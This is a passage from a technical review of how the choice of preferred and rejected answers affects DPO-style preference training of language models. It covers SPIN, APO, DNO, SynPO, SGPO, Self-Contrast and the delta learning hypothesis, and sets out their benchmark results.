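D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the result to the contrastive loss, which training can lower by using any difference between the preferred and rejected answers, even one unrelated to quality. Answers from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct differ in their openings, formatting, length and phrasing. If the preferred answer always comes from one model and the rejected answer from the other, a policy can tell them apart by style alone.

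Pan and colleagues derived the reward $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ for DPO. When the teacher writes the preferred answers and the policy writes the rejected ones, this formula rewards every feature more common in the teacher's answers than in the policy's. It rewards a correct count of restaurants only to the extent that the count distinguishes the teacher's answers from the policy's.

A revision removes part of this difference. In the earlier example about restaurants in Paris, the answer and its revision begin with the same 15 words, whose contributions to the DPO gradient cancel exactly. After the first word that differs, the contributions of matching words cancel only roughly, because each token's probability depends on the text before it.

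Even a revision reflects some of the teacher's style, though. Besides correcting the number of Paris restaurants, GPT-4 Turbo cut the closing question to the user and added a remark about Paris being a culinary capital. The policy learns from all three changes at once.

The implicit rewards on held-out pairs moved in much the same way for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, so the training curves didn't show the large difference in their benchmark results.

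### Fixing the direction with APO

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO to settle in advance whether the preferred answer becomes more or less probable, which DPO leaves open. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

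APO-zero treats the two answers separately, and its loss falls as $\hat r_w$ rises and as $\hat r_l$ falls. $\sigma$ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens on both sides, so an answer loses its influence on training once its probability has moved far from where it started.

At the first step of APO-down, both rewards are zero and the two loss terms that contain $\hat r_w$ have equal and opposite slopes, so the step only lowers the rejected answer's reward. As the gap between the rewards grows, the second term flattens and the first dominates, so the preferred answer's reward starts to fall as well.

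A developer would want to make the preferred answers less probable when the policy already writes better ones. Suppose the preferred answers in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the policy's own answers 9. The pairs still contain useful information about what makes an answer better, but making the preferred answers more probable would make the policy worse. The off-policy judge dataset is a case like this, since weaker models wrote about 80% of its preferred answers, and APO-down was the best loss for it. On the revisions, which were better than what the policy wrote, APO-zero gained 7.65 points and APO-down lost 1.05.

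Early in training, DPO behaved like APO-zero, with high rewards for both answers, and later it behaved like APO-down. It was not the best loss on any of the four datasets.

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and is meant for cases where that answer is better than the policy's. The fresh answers were better, but training on them with APO-zero still lowered the model's score by 1.70 points. The loss can control whether the preferred answer becomes more probable, but it can't single out the features that make it better.

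### Teacher answers in safety training

The same kind of pair did worse still in safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model went through SFT on a mixture of general and safety data, then DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts. The prompts stayed the same while the source of the answers changed.

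For the test, each model answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5, averaged over the six models.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that human raters chose in the dataset | Policy's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's answer | Policy's own | 55% | 33–69% |
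| GPT-4o's answer | Policy's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of a pool from six small models | Worst of that pool | 28% | 3–45% |
| The dataset's original pair | The dataset's original pair | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of a pool from eleven models | Worst of that pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best of the policy's own samples | Worst of the policy's own samples | 14% | 1–29% |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers from the pools and from the policy's own samples. In the first three rows, the policy's own answer was automatically rejected without being compared to the preferred answer, as in SPIN.

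In a separate experiment with general prompts from UltraFeedback, all the sources produced nearly equal scores on five standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages ranged from 56% to 58%. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would have been unlikely to notice a bad source.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem with using GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones to shallow cues. With those answers, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, while with the policy's own judged samples it fell slowly. A simple linear classifier could also tell GPT-4o's answers from the policy's almost without error. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient shrinks toward zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so if style is enough to rank every pair, the policy learns little about safety.

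Across all the models and datasets, the safest models came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. Safety was poor when the pairs were too easy to separate. It was also poor when they were hardly separable, probably because the answers barely differed in safety or the labels were inconsistent.

Attempts to find the cue failed. In a run with human-chosen answers as the preferred ones, 51% of the test answers were harmful. The figure was 49% after matching the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs of equal relevance. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so neither length nor relevance explains much.

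Mislabeling is another possible explanation. These models had already had some safety training, so some of their answers were presumably proper refusals. The three automatic pairings reject those refusals along with the models' other answers, whereas a reward model can mark them as preferred. The results partly support this explanation, because the pool of eleven models also contained answers from GPT-4o and the larger models, and the rate there was 22%, so most of the damage disappeared once the pairing included a check of which answer was safer.

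The advantage of the policy's own samples over that pool is also uncertain. A cruder measure counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the pool of eleven did better on five of the six models and tied on the sixth, with an average of 36% of answers counted as harmful, against 54% for the policy's own samples. The automatic pairings did worst on both measures.

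### When the policy's answer is the better one

A rule that always rejects the policy's answer mislabels more pairs as the policy improves. Training on a mislabeled pair lowers the probability of the better answer.

Rosset and colleagues built Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) to handle preferences that no single score per answer can express, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In DNO's theoretical form, an answer's reward is the chance that a judge prefers it to an answer sampled from the current policy. Each round shifts probability toward answers with a high reward. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

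The practical version is much simpler and amounts to several rounds of DPO on pairs from a judged pool:

1. For each prompt, the policy writes five answers, and one answer from GPT-4 Turbo joins them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo rates all six side by side on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. Any answer with a 5 or 6 can be preferred, and it forms a pair with each answer rated at least two points lower. If the preferred answer is the policy's own, one point is enough.
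4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, with its own version from the start of the round as the reference model.

Each of the three rounds used a different third of UltraFeedback's prompts, along with some pairs from earlier rounds.

A fixed rule of always preferring the teacher's answer quickly goes out of date. At the start of the first round, the policy's answers had an average rating of 3.46, compared with 4.99 for those of the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo. By the third round, the policy's answers averaged 5.25 and the teacher's 4.59. That round had 32,400 pairs in which a policy answer beat the teacher's and 7,100 in which the teacher's answer won. These counts overstate the policy's advantage, because each pool has five policy answers and only one from the teacher, and a policy answer needs a smaller margin to win.

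To test the rule, Rosset and colleagues ran two stricter versions. One followed SPIN and always preferred the teacher's answer. In the other, which they call DNO-Restrictive, the judge still rated every answer, but they trained only on pairs that the teacher's answer had won. In the last round, 9,900 pairs met this condition, while SPIN's rule would have produced about 100,000. Some of the other 90,000 may have been mislabeled and many must have been close to ties, but training under SPIN's rule would have treated them all as clear wins for the teacher.

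In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation, based on experiments they had run in 2024. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy and GPT-4o as the teacher. They repeated both stricter versions and added a third in which the pool contained no teacher answers. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, against GPT-4 Turbo in the original study and against GPT-4o in the new one. LC stands for length-controlled.

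| Which answer can be preferred | Original, LC | Original, raw | New study, LC | New study, raw | New study, average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 10.76 | 6.99 | 31.71 | 35.51 | 2,237 characters |
| Teacher's, always | 16.18 | 16.13 | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Teacher's, if the judge agrees | 21.61 | 19.21 | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
| Any highly rated answer | 22.59 | 24.97 | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
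| Any highly rated answer, no teacher in the pool | – | – | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |

In both studies, SPIN's rule ranked last of the three on the length-controlled rate, and the rule that lets the policy's answers win ranked first. The new study also suggests that the teacher's answers matter, since the policy gained 12.2 points over the starting model with them and only 5.3 without them.

DNO also did better than SPIN's rule on GSM8K, which is scored without an AI judge. In the original study, the starting model solved 63.5% of the problems. After three rounds, the model trained with SPIN's rule solved 44.8% and the DNO model solved 54.2%, so the drop was about half as large with the judged pool. On MT-Bench the two rules scored about the same, with 7.55 for SPIN's rule and 7.48 for DNO.

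The new figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the full procedure's advantage comes entirely from the length correction. On the raw win rate, SPIN's rule scored 41.99% and the full procedure 41.77%. Tsai and colleagues have not validated the correction for answers this long. They also trained each configuration only once. Their main run of the full procedure scored 45.32%, while a run with the same settings for choosing pairs, but with separate scripts and a cap on training steps, scored 37.72%. Differences in implementation can evidently change the result by about as much as the choice of rule.

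GPT-4o was the teacher, the rater, the opponent and the final judge, so part of the gain may come from the policy becoming more like GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated answers, its own was always last in the list. The always-teacher rule only approximates SPIN, because its preferred answers were newly generated by GPT-4o, whereas SPIN takes them from the policy's own SFT dataset.

The most useful finding is probably when the policy's answers overtook those of the teacher, GPT-4o. In the first round, GPT-4o rated its own answers 1.58 points higher than the policy's on average. The two were level in the second round, and the policy's answers were 0.26 points ahead in the third. Always preferring the teacher's answers was therefore reasonable in the first round but a poor rule after that.

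Choosing from a judged pool costs more than SPIN. The new study used about 126,000 GPT-4o calls for roughly 64,000 prompts, one to answer each prompt and one to rate the pool, and a run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. With the cheaper Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the rater, the policy kept 62% of the length-controlled gain.

### Training the model to revise its own answers

Getting revisions from a teacher requires one call per prompt throughout training. Two methods from 2025 use the teacher only at the beginning, to train a model that can do the revising, which their papers call the improver.

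*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynPO, which starts from 18,000 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. In each round, a copy of the initial model learns to turn the current policy's answer into GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same prompt. This improver then rewrites the policy's answers to about 50,000 new prompts, which another copy of the model generated from random keywords. The rewritten answer is preferred, and the initial model's answer is rejected. A small scoring model filters out pairs whose scores are too close. Training restarts from the initial model every round, so the rejected answers always come from the model that training starts from.

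After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B had risen from 5.4% to 32.1%, and that of Mistral-7B from 6.6% to 34.0%. Dong and colleagues also tried simpler ways of using the same 18,000 teacher answers with Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the initial SFT | 5.4% |
| Teacher answers preferred, policy's own rejected | 11.6% |
| SFT on the teacher answers | 20.1% |
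| SFT on the teacher answers, then pairs with new samples | 24.6% |
| SynPO, four rounds | 32.1% |

The middle rows repeat the Stronger Preferred result with a different loss and a weaker starting model. Training on pairs of fresh teacher answers and the policy's own answers was again worse than plain SFT on the teacher answers, although this time it did not harm the policy. The pairs helped only after SFT had brought the policy closer to the teacher. SPIN follows the same order, training its policy on the targets before using them as preferred answers.

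SynPO's own lead is harder to interpret because it trained on far more prompts and other models helped choose its pairs. The filter for Llama was ArmoRM, a separate reward model built on Llama 3 and trained on preference data, although the paper describes it as Llama 3 itself. Mistral used a much smaller scoring model with 0.4 billion parameters. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 34.7 to 31.1, while Llama's rose from 51.9 to 55.7. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's better filter, which was more likely to catch wrong answers among the rewritten ones.

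*SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both policy and improver. First, GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's answers to about 7,000 prompts, using a good reference answer as a guide. Each revision must stay close to the original wording and be no better than the reference answer. The model learns how to improve an answer from these revisions and from some fresh answers by GPT-4 Turbo. It then answers about 60,000 new prompts, rewrites each answer with the SFT target as a guide, and trains with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original.

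One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the choice of preferred answer. With Llama-3-8B and the same kind of rejected answers, the length-controlled win rate was 15.0% when the SFT target was preferred and 20.6% when the model's own rewritten answer was preferred. The rewritten answers were also more probable under the policy than the targets. The raw win rates were 10.2% and 26.2%, a larger difference that probably comes partly from longer answers.

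Lee and colleagues credit much of SGPO's success to the shared model, which they say keeps the revisions on-policy. With Qwen2.5-7B, SGPO reached 25.2%, while two versions with a separate improver reached 6.6% and 11.6%. But the shared model had been trained on more than 13,000 answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and in the other two versions only the improver had. That training could also explain the gap, since SynPO's table shows how much plain SFT on such answers can improve a model. The reported results don't include a score for the shared model after the first step, which would have separated the two explanations.

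The rewritten answers may not be better than the originals. In one of the paper's examples, the user writes that all answers must stay under 200 words from now on, and the improved answer opens by repeating the user's sentence. In another, the improved answer replaces one confident description of a piece of software with a different one, and the method doesn't check which is true. An improver can learn to make answers look better without making them correct, so its output on factual or mathematical prompts needs a separate check.

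### Which source to use

Before choosing, a developer should find out how often the candidates for the preferred answer are better than the policy's own responses. A comparison on a few hundred prompts is enough if the judge is a person or a model unrelated to the teacher.

If the existing SFT targets beat the policy's answers nearly every time and the policy has already trained on those targets, SPIN's rule takes the fewest resources and should do for a first round. If the better answers come from a teacher whose answers the policy has never trained on, it is safer to run SFT on them first or have the teacher revise the policy's answers. A revision takes one teacher call per prompt, the same as a fresh answer, so there is little reason to pair fresh answers with the policy's own immediately. Once the policy wins a sizable share of the comparisons, a judge should decide each pair, with the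 teacher's answer among the candidates if the developer can afford it. For refusals and other safety behavior, judged pairs have a much better record than automatic ones, and they don't need answers from a stronger model.

Several signs suggest that a source of preferred answers is a bad one:

- SFT on the preferred answers alone gives a better model than training on the pairs.
- A judge often rates the rejected answer above the preferred one.
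- A simple classifier can tell preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly.
- The training loss drops to nearly zero within the first few steps.
- Win rates rise while scores on GSM8K or a safety test get worse.

The first is the most direct and requires one extra training run. A healthy-looking loss curve isn't enough to show that a source of preferred answers is suitable, since the implicit rewards looked much the same for GPT-4 Turbo's revisions as for answers it wrote from scratch.

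## Choosing and grading the rejected answers

In SPIN, the rejected answer is whatever the policy generates. A developer can instead sample several answers to each prompt, score them, and reject the worst, a random one, or one nearly as good as the preferred answer. The developer can also discard pairs whose answers are too close in quality. All of these methods take sampling time, and most need a judge or a reward model.

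The experiments suggest that choosing rejected answers carefully matters mainly at the extremes of quality. Across a wide middle range, the quality of the rejected answer barely changes the trained model. The model learns much less when the rejected answer is almost as good as the preferred one. In one large experiment, it also learned much less when the rejected answers were the very worst out of hundreds.

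### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They started with Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT but no preference training. They gathered existing answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and sorted them into five tiers. Then they trained the policy with DPO (β = 0.1) on pairs of answers from different tiers. The table shows the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. The reward model's average scores were −0.93 for the best tier, −3.22 for high, −4.18 for medium, −4.90 for low and −8.54 for worst.

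| Preferred | Rejected | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | – | 12.7 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
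| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 |

Improving the preferred answer raised the win rate about five times as much, per point of reward score, as worsening the rejected answer did. The win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the preferred answer improved, with the worst answer always rejected. It stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when the best answer was always preferred, whichever tier the rejected answer came from.

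Pan and colleagues see no consistent trend across the negatives, which fits their results on the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset (4,603 prompts), where the win rate moved up and down between 19.2% and 20.9%. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate and the MMLU and IFEval scores all rose with each drop in the quality of the negatives, so lower-quality negatives probably do have a small effect.

Better preferred answers also widened the gap between the two halves of the pair, so the tiers alone can't tell quality from contrast. Pan and colleagues therefore built further datasets from UltraFeedback in which they controlled both:

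| Average score of preferred answers | Average gap to rejected answers | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Rows 1 and 2 have the same preferred answers and differ only in their rejected answers, as do rows 3 and 4. Widening the gap by changing only the rejected answers added 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Improving the preferred answers while keeping the gap nearly constant added 8.7 points (row 1 against row 5) and 7.1 points (row 4 against row 6). The paper also reports a larger effect for the gap, 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the datasets compared there also differ in the quality of their preferred answers.

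Most of these negatives came from the many models behind UltraFeedback and from Mistral models, not from the policy itself. The experiment therefore shows that a negative's grade matters little when other models write it, which doesn't quite answer the question for SPIN, where the policy writes the negatives. The experiment also didn't test near-ties, since even the best and high tiers are 2.3 points apart on average.

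Pan and colleagues cite an earlier result by Khaki and colleagues that fits theirs. Khaki and colleagues always used the best of several sampled answers as the preferred one, and found that rejecting a random one of the others worked about as well as rejecting the worst.

### What the ratio predicts

By Theorem 4.3 of Pan and colleagues, a fully trained DPO run multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. This factor depends on how often each kind of answer appears among the rejected answers compared with the preferred ones, not on the average quality of the rejected answers.

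Suppose answers to a prompt come in four kinds: correct and clear, correct but terse, wrong, and nonsense. The policy starts out producing them 20%, 30%, 49% and 1% of the time. Among the preferred answers the shares are 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. With β = 1, the formula gives these results for different sources of negatives:

| Source of negatives | Its mix (clear / terse / wrong / nonsense) | Trained policy's mix |
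|---|---|---|
| Policy's own samples | 20 / 30 / 49 / 1 | 60 / 30 / 9 / 1 |
| Half own samples, half nonsense | 10 / 15 / 24.5 / 50.5 | 61 / 30 / 9 / 0 |
| Almost all nonsense | 1 / 1 / 1 / 97 | 47 / 35 / 17 / 0 |
| Clear, but often wrong | 60 / 10 / 29 / 1 | 16 / 71 / 12 / 1 |
| Same as the preferred answers | 60 / 30 / 9 / 1 | 20 / 30 / 49 / 1 |

In the second row, replacing half of the policy's samples with nonsense makes the negatives far worse on average but hardly changes the trained policy. The replacement halves the share of every other kind of answer, so the ratios for those kinds all double, and scaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels the doubling. Pan and colleagues make the more general point that two sets of negatives can differ a great deal and still train similar policies if they differ only where preferred answers are rare.

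In the third row, almost all the negatives are nonsense. They no longer contain more wrong answers than clear ones, so training on them doesn't push the policy away from wrong answers in particular. Training still favors what is common among the preferred answers, but the policy ends up wrong 17% of the time instead of 9%. Limited training probably makes this worse, because pairs with nonsense are easy to rank and soon contribute little to the gradient.

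The fourth row shows the biggest problem with deliberately picking good negatives. Clear answers are as common among the rejected as among the preferred, so training does not reward clarity. Terse answers are three times as common among the preferred, so the policy becomes mostly terse. Its share of clear answers falls from 20% to 16%, although 60% of the preferred answers are clear. In the last row, the two sources are identical and the policy learns nothing.

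Real runs use a smaller β and stop early, so these percentages are only illustrations. But they show why there is no single rule for how bad a rejected answer should be. A useful one contains the errors the policy makes and lacks the good qualities the policy should learn.

Sampling temperature also changes the ratio. Temperature controls how varied a model's answers are: a low value concentrates on likely words, and at zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the likeliest one. If the negatives come from the policy at temperature $T$, whole answers appear with a probability roughly proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/T}$, and with β = 1 the formula gives

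$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_w(y \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 - 1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ the last factor disappears and the policy matches the preferred answers. At $T = 0.7$ that factor's exponent is about −0.43, so among answers equally common in the preferred set, training favors those to which the policy had assigned the lowest probability. Tsai and colleagues sampled at 0.7 but didn't compare temperatures, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

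### How bad is too bad

The strongest evidence on grading a policy's own samples comes from *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025). A common method is to sample five answers per prompt, score them with a reward model, and use the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one. When Xiao and colleagues raised the number of samples toward 200, the trained models stopped improving and often got worse, even though more samples should produce better pairs.

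To find out whether the chosen or the rejected answer caused the problem, they sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt at temperature 0.8 and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for that prompt. They then picked seven answers per prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four starting models on each dataset, for 84 runs in all. The table gives length-controlled win rates from a partial repeat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 answers per prompt. Before preference training, that model scored 23.75%.

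| Rejected answer | Best answer preferred | Answer at μ + 2σ preferred |
|---|---|---|
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| Worst of 400 | 42.01 | 39.35 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the answer at μ − 2σ, and this choice gave the best score in both columns. It seems just as important that, with the best answer preferred, raising the rejected answer's grade from μ − 2σ to the average lowered the score by less than one point. Within that range, these results are consistent with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the grade of the rejected answer matters little.

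Results are much worse outside this range. Near-best negatives improved the policy by only 4.7 points, and the training loss for these pairs barely fell, which suggests that the model couldn't distinguish the two answers. Using the worst of 400 responses as the negative gave scores 7 to 11 points lower than using one at μ − 2σ. These pairs had the lowest training loss of all, so a low loss again did not indicate a good dataset.

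Each result is a single run, but three of the runs are similar enough to give a rough estimate of the noise. Xiao and colleagues also tried negatives at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ with 200 samples per prompt. Few of the 200 answers fall that far below the mean, so the closest one is usually the worst. These two runs therefore nearly repeat the run with the worst answer. The three scored 43.11%, 43.61% and 44.10%, while the run at μ − 2σ scored 48.12%. Since the three similar runs differ by only about one point, a difference of four points is probably real.

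Xiao and colleagues attribute the worst answer's poor performance as a negative to overfitting to outliers. The expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, so with hundreds of samples every pair becomes an extreme contrast that is easy to learn but from which the policy learns little about ordinary answers. A compatible explanation, based on the ratio, is that the worst of 400 samples contain failures the policy almost never produces. Some of these worst samples may also be ordinary answers that the reward model scored badly by mistake.

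In their final recipe, Xiao and colleagues use the best of all the samples as the preferred answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. They call the worst of five a stand-in for μ − 2σ. For normally distributed scores, it is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, but that is still in the range where the values in the table change little. More samples did help with this rule. All four models improved as the number rose from 5 to 100, and only Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200.

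The policy also wrote the preferred answers in these pairs, so the results apply only partly to SPIN. They still suggest that SPIN's use of one random sample is more reasonable than it looks. If scores are normally distributed, about 84% of random samples score below μ + σ. As long as the target is at least as good as the policy's best samples, most random samples fall in the range where the exact score matters little.

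### More samples and wider margins

Tsai and colleagues re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization, using GPT-4o to rate the answers from 0 to 6, and varied two settings relevant to the same question.

The first setting was the number of policy answers per prompt. With one, three, five and seven samples, the length-controlled win rate was 44.90%, 45.96%, 43.90% and 44.15%, showing no trend. The average rating of the negatives stayed between 3.35 and 3.44 because the rule for forming pairs was the same each time. The number of pairs rose about tenfold, from 6,733 with one sample to 68,819 with seven, but the extra pairs were of the same quality and brought no measurable gain.

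The other setting was the minimum margin between the two ratings. A wider margin forces the negatives to be worse:

| Minimum margin | Average rating of negatives | Pairs | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 148,764 | 36.60 |
| 2 | 3.39 | 55,402 | 37.72 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 24,926 | 38.99 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 13,575 | 37.38 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1,815 | 38.13 |

The preferred answers' average rating stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, so the comparison nearly holds their quality fixed while the rejected answers range from mediocre to terrible. The win rate varied by at most 2.4 points, and every margin improved on the starting model's 31.71%.

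But the amount of data fell 82-fold at the same time, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. At 32 pairs per step, 1,815 pairs make 57 training steps, while 148,764 would make more than 4,600, although Tsai and colleagues capped each round at 2,000. If more data helps, the terrible negatives must have been more useful per pair, and a comparison with equal amounts of data would favor them. If long training hurts, the mediocre negatives were at a disadvantage. The sample sweep is weak evidence that the amount of data matters little here, but its smallest dataset was still almost four times as large as the dataset with a margin of five.

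The prompts changed as well. A pair can have a margin of five only if one answer scores 5 or 6 and the other 0 or 1, and prompts that produce both are probably unusual. A clean comparison would use the same prompts and the same number of pairs at each margin, with several runs for each.

They didn't test training without a margin. Rosset and colleagues did in the original study and found that keeping only pairs with a wide gap worked better than using all pairs. Together, the two studies support requiring some minimum gap but don't show that its exact size matters.

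### Many negatives for one target

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, proposed a way to select negatives without a judge or reward model. Their method, Self-Contrast, uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The steps are:

1. Train the model on the SFT targets.
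2. Sample 32 answers to each prompt, or 64 if the dataset will use 16 negatives per prompt.
3. Measure how similar each answer's embedding is to the target's, and discard the most similar answers, since these are the likeliest to be good.
4. Choose 1, 8 or 16 of the remaining answers at random, pair each with the target and train with DPO.

Liu and colleagues used Mistral-7B and three datasets: UltraChat, Nectar and HH-RLHF. Each Nectar prompt comes with seven ranked answers, and the top one served as the target. HH-RLHF is a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. For HH-RLHF, the score is how often a reward model rated the trained model's answer above the dataset's.

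| Training | UltraChat, MT-Bench | Nectar, MT-Bench | HH-RLHF, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.02 |
| DPO on ready-made preference pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.74 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.53 |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.26 |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.72 |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.45 |

The filter improved results more than the extra negatives did, although the paper emphasizes the number of negatives. SPIN and Self-Contrast with one negative differ mainly in the filter, which added 0.20 and 0.22 points on MT-Bench and 3.7 points of win rate. Going from 1 to 16 negatives added a further 0.12, 0.13 and 3.2 points. Shen and colleagues treated a difference of 0.11 on MT-Bench as noise, so the extra negatives may have had no effect on the two datasets scored with MT-Bench. The average on the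 six leaderboard benchmarks also barely changed, going from 58.9 to 59.0 on UltraChat and from 63.4 to 63.3 on Nectar. Using 16 negatives also produces 16 times as many pairs, so longer training could explain some of the gain on HH-RLHF.

Liu and colleagues offer a statistical argument for using many negatives. They assume that good answers to a prompt are much alike while bad ones differ widely, so most of the noise in the gradient comes from the negatives, and averaging over more of them reduces it. Suppose the gradient from negatives has three times the standard deviation of the gradient from preferred answers, and the two are independent. Their theorem implies that one preferred answer with nine negatives estimates the ideal gradient as accurately as five ordinary pairs. Adding more negatives can never make the estimate more accurate than ten pairs would, because the noise from the single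 preferred answer remains. The assumption fits refusals and math answers fairly well, but it fits advice and creative writing badly because good answers there vary a lot.

Liu and colleagues varied the filter from keeping all samples to keeping only the 1/16 least similar to the target. As the filter tightened, the share of negatives that a separate reward model scored below the target rose steadily. The trained model improved at first and then got worse, because the answers least like the target were often off-topic or too easy to tell apart from it. Keeping the least similar quarter worked best on UltraChat and Nectar, while on HH-RLHF Liu and colleagues kept three quarters.

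Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with a reward model. A filter has to remove the negatives that are as good as the target without leaving only the very bad ones. Embedding similarity is a crude way to do this. A wrong answer to a math problem can share nearly all its words with the right one, so the filter would discard a negative that isolates the mistake.

### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

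*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on pairs of mediocre answers can improve a good model. The hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the "delta"), even when both are worse than what it already writes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as Pan and colleagues argue, the quality of the preferred answers limits how good the model can become.

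In a toy experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initually put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its answers. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised it to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the labels cut the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

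The first DPO run used the same preferred answers as SFT but pushed the model in the opposite direction because of its choice of rejected answers. The rejected answers had two headings, fewer than the preferred ones, so training favored headings. If they had been the policy's own samples, they would have had more headings than the preferred answers, and training should have reduced the number of headings.

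Geng and colleagues then tested the idea at a realistic scale with Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model Pan and colleagues also used. For each prompt, a small model wrote the preferred answer and an even smaller one wrote the rejected answer, with no judge. They compared this data with the original Tülu 3 preference data, in which GPT-4o rated answers from much larger models at a cost of about $10,000.

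| Training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about level with the starting model, but training on its answers paired with worse ones added 6.2 points. Always preferring the larger model's answer matched GPT-4o's ratings 80.5% of the time. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, no improvement.

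Geng and colleagues measured how large the gap must be by training on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and having GPT-4o rate each model's answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. If all of Pan and colleagues' pairs were already past this threshold, that would explain why they saw so little effect from the negatives. Nobody has checked this directly, because the two studies used different rating scales.

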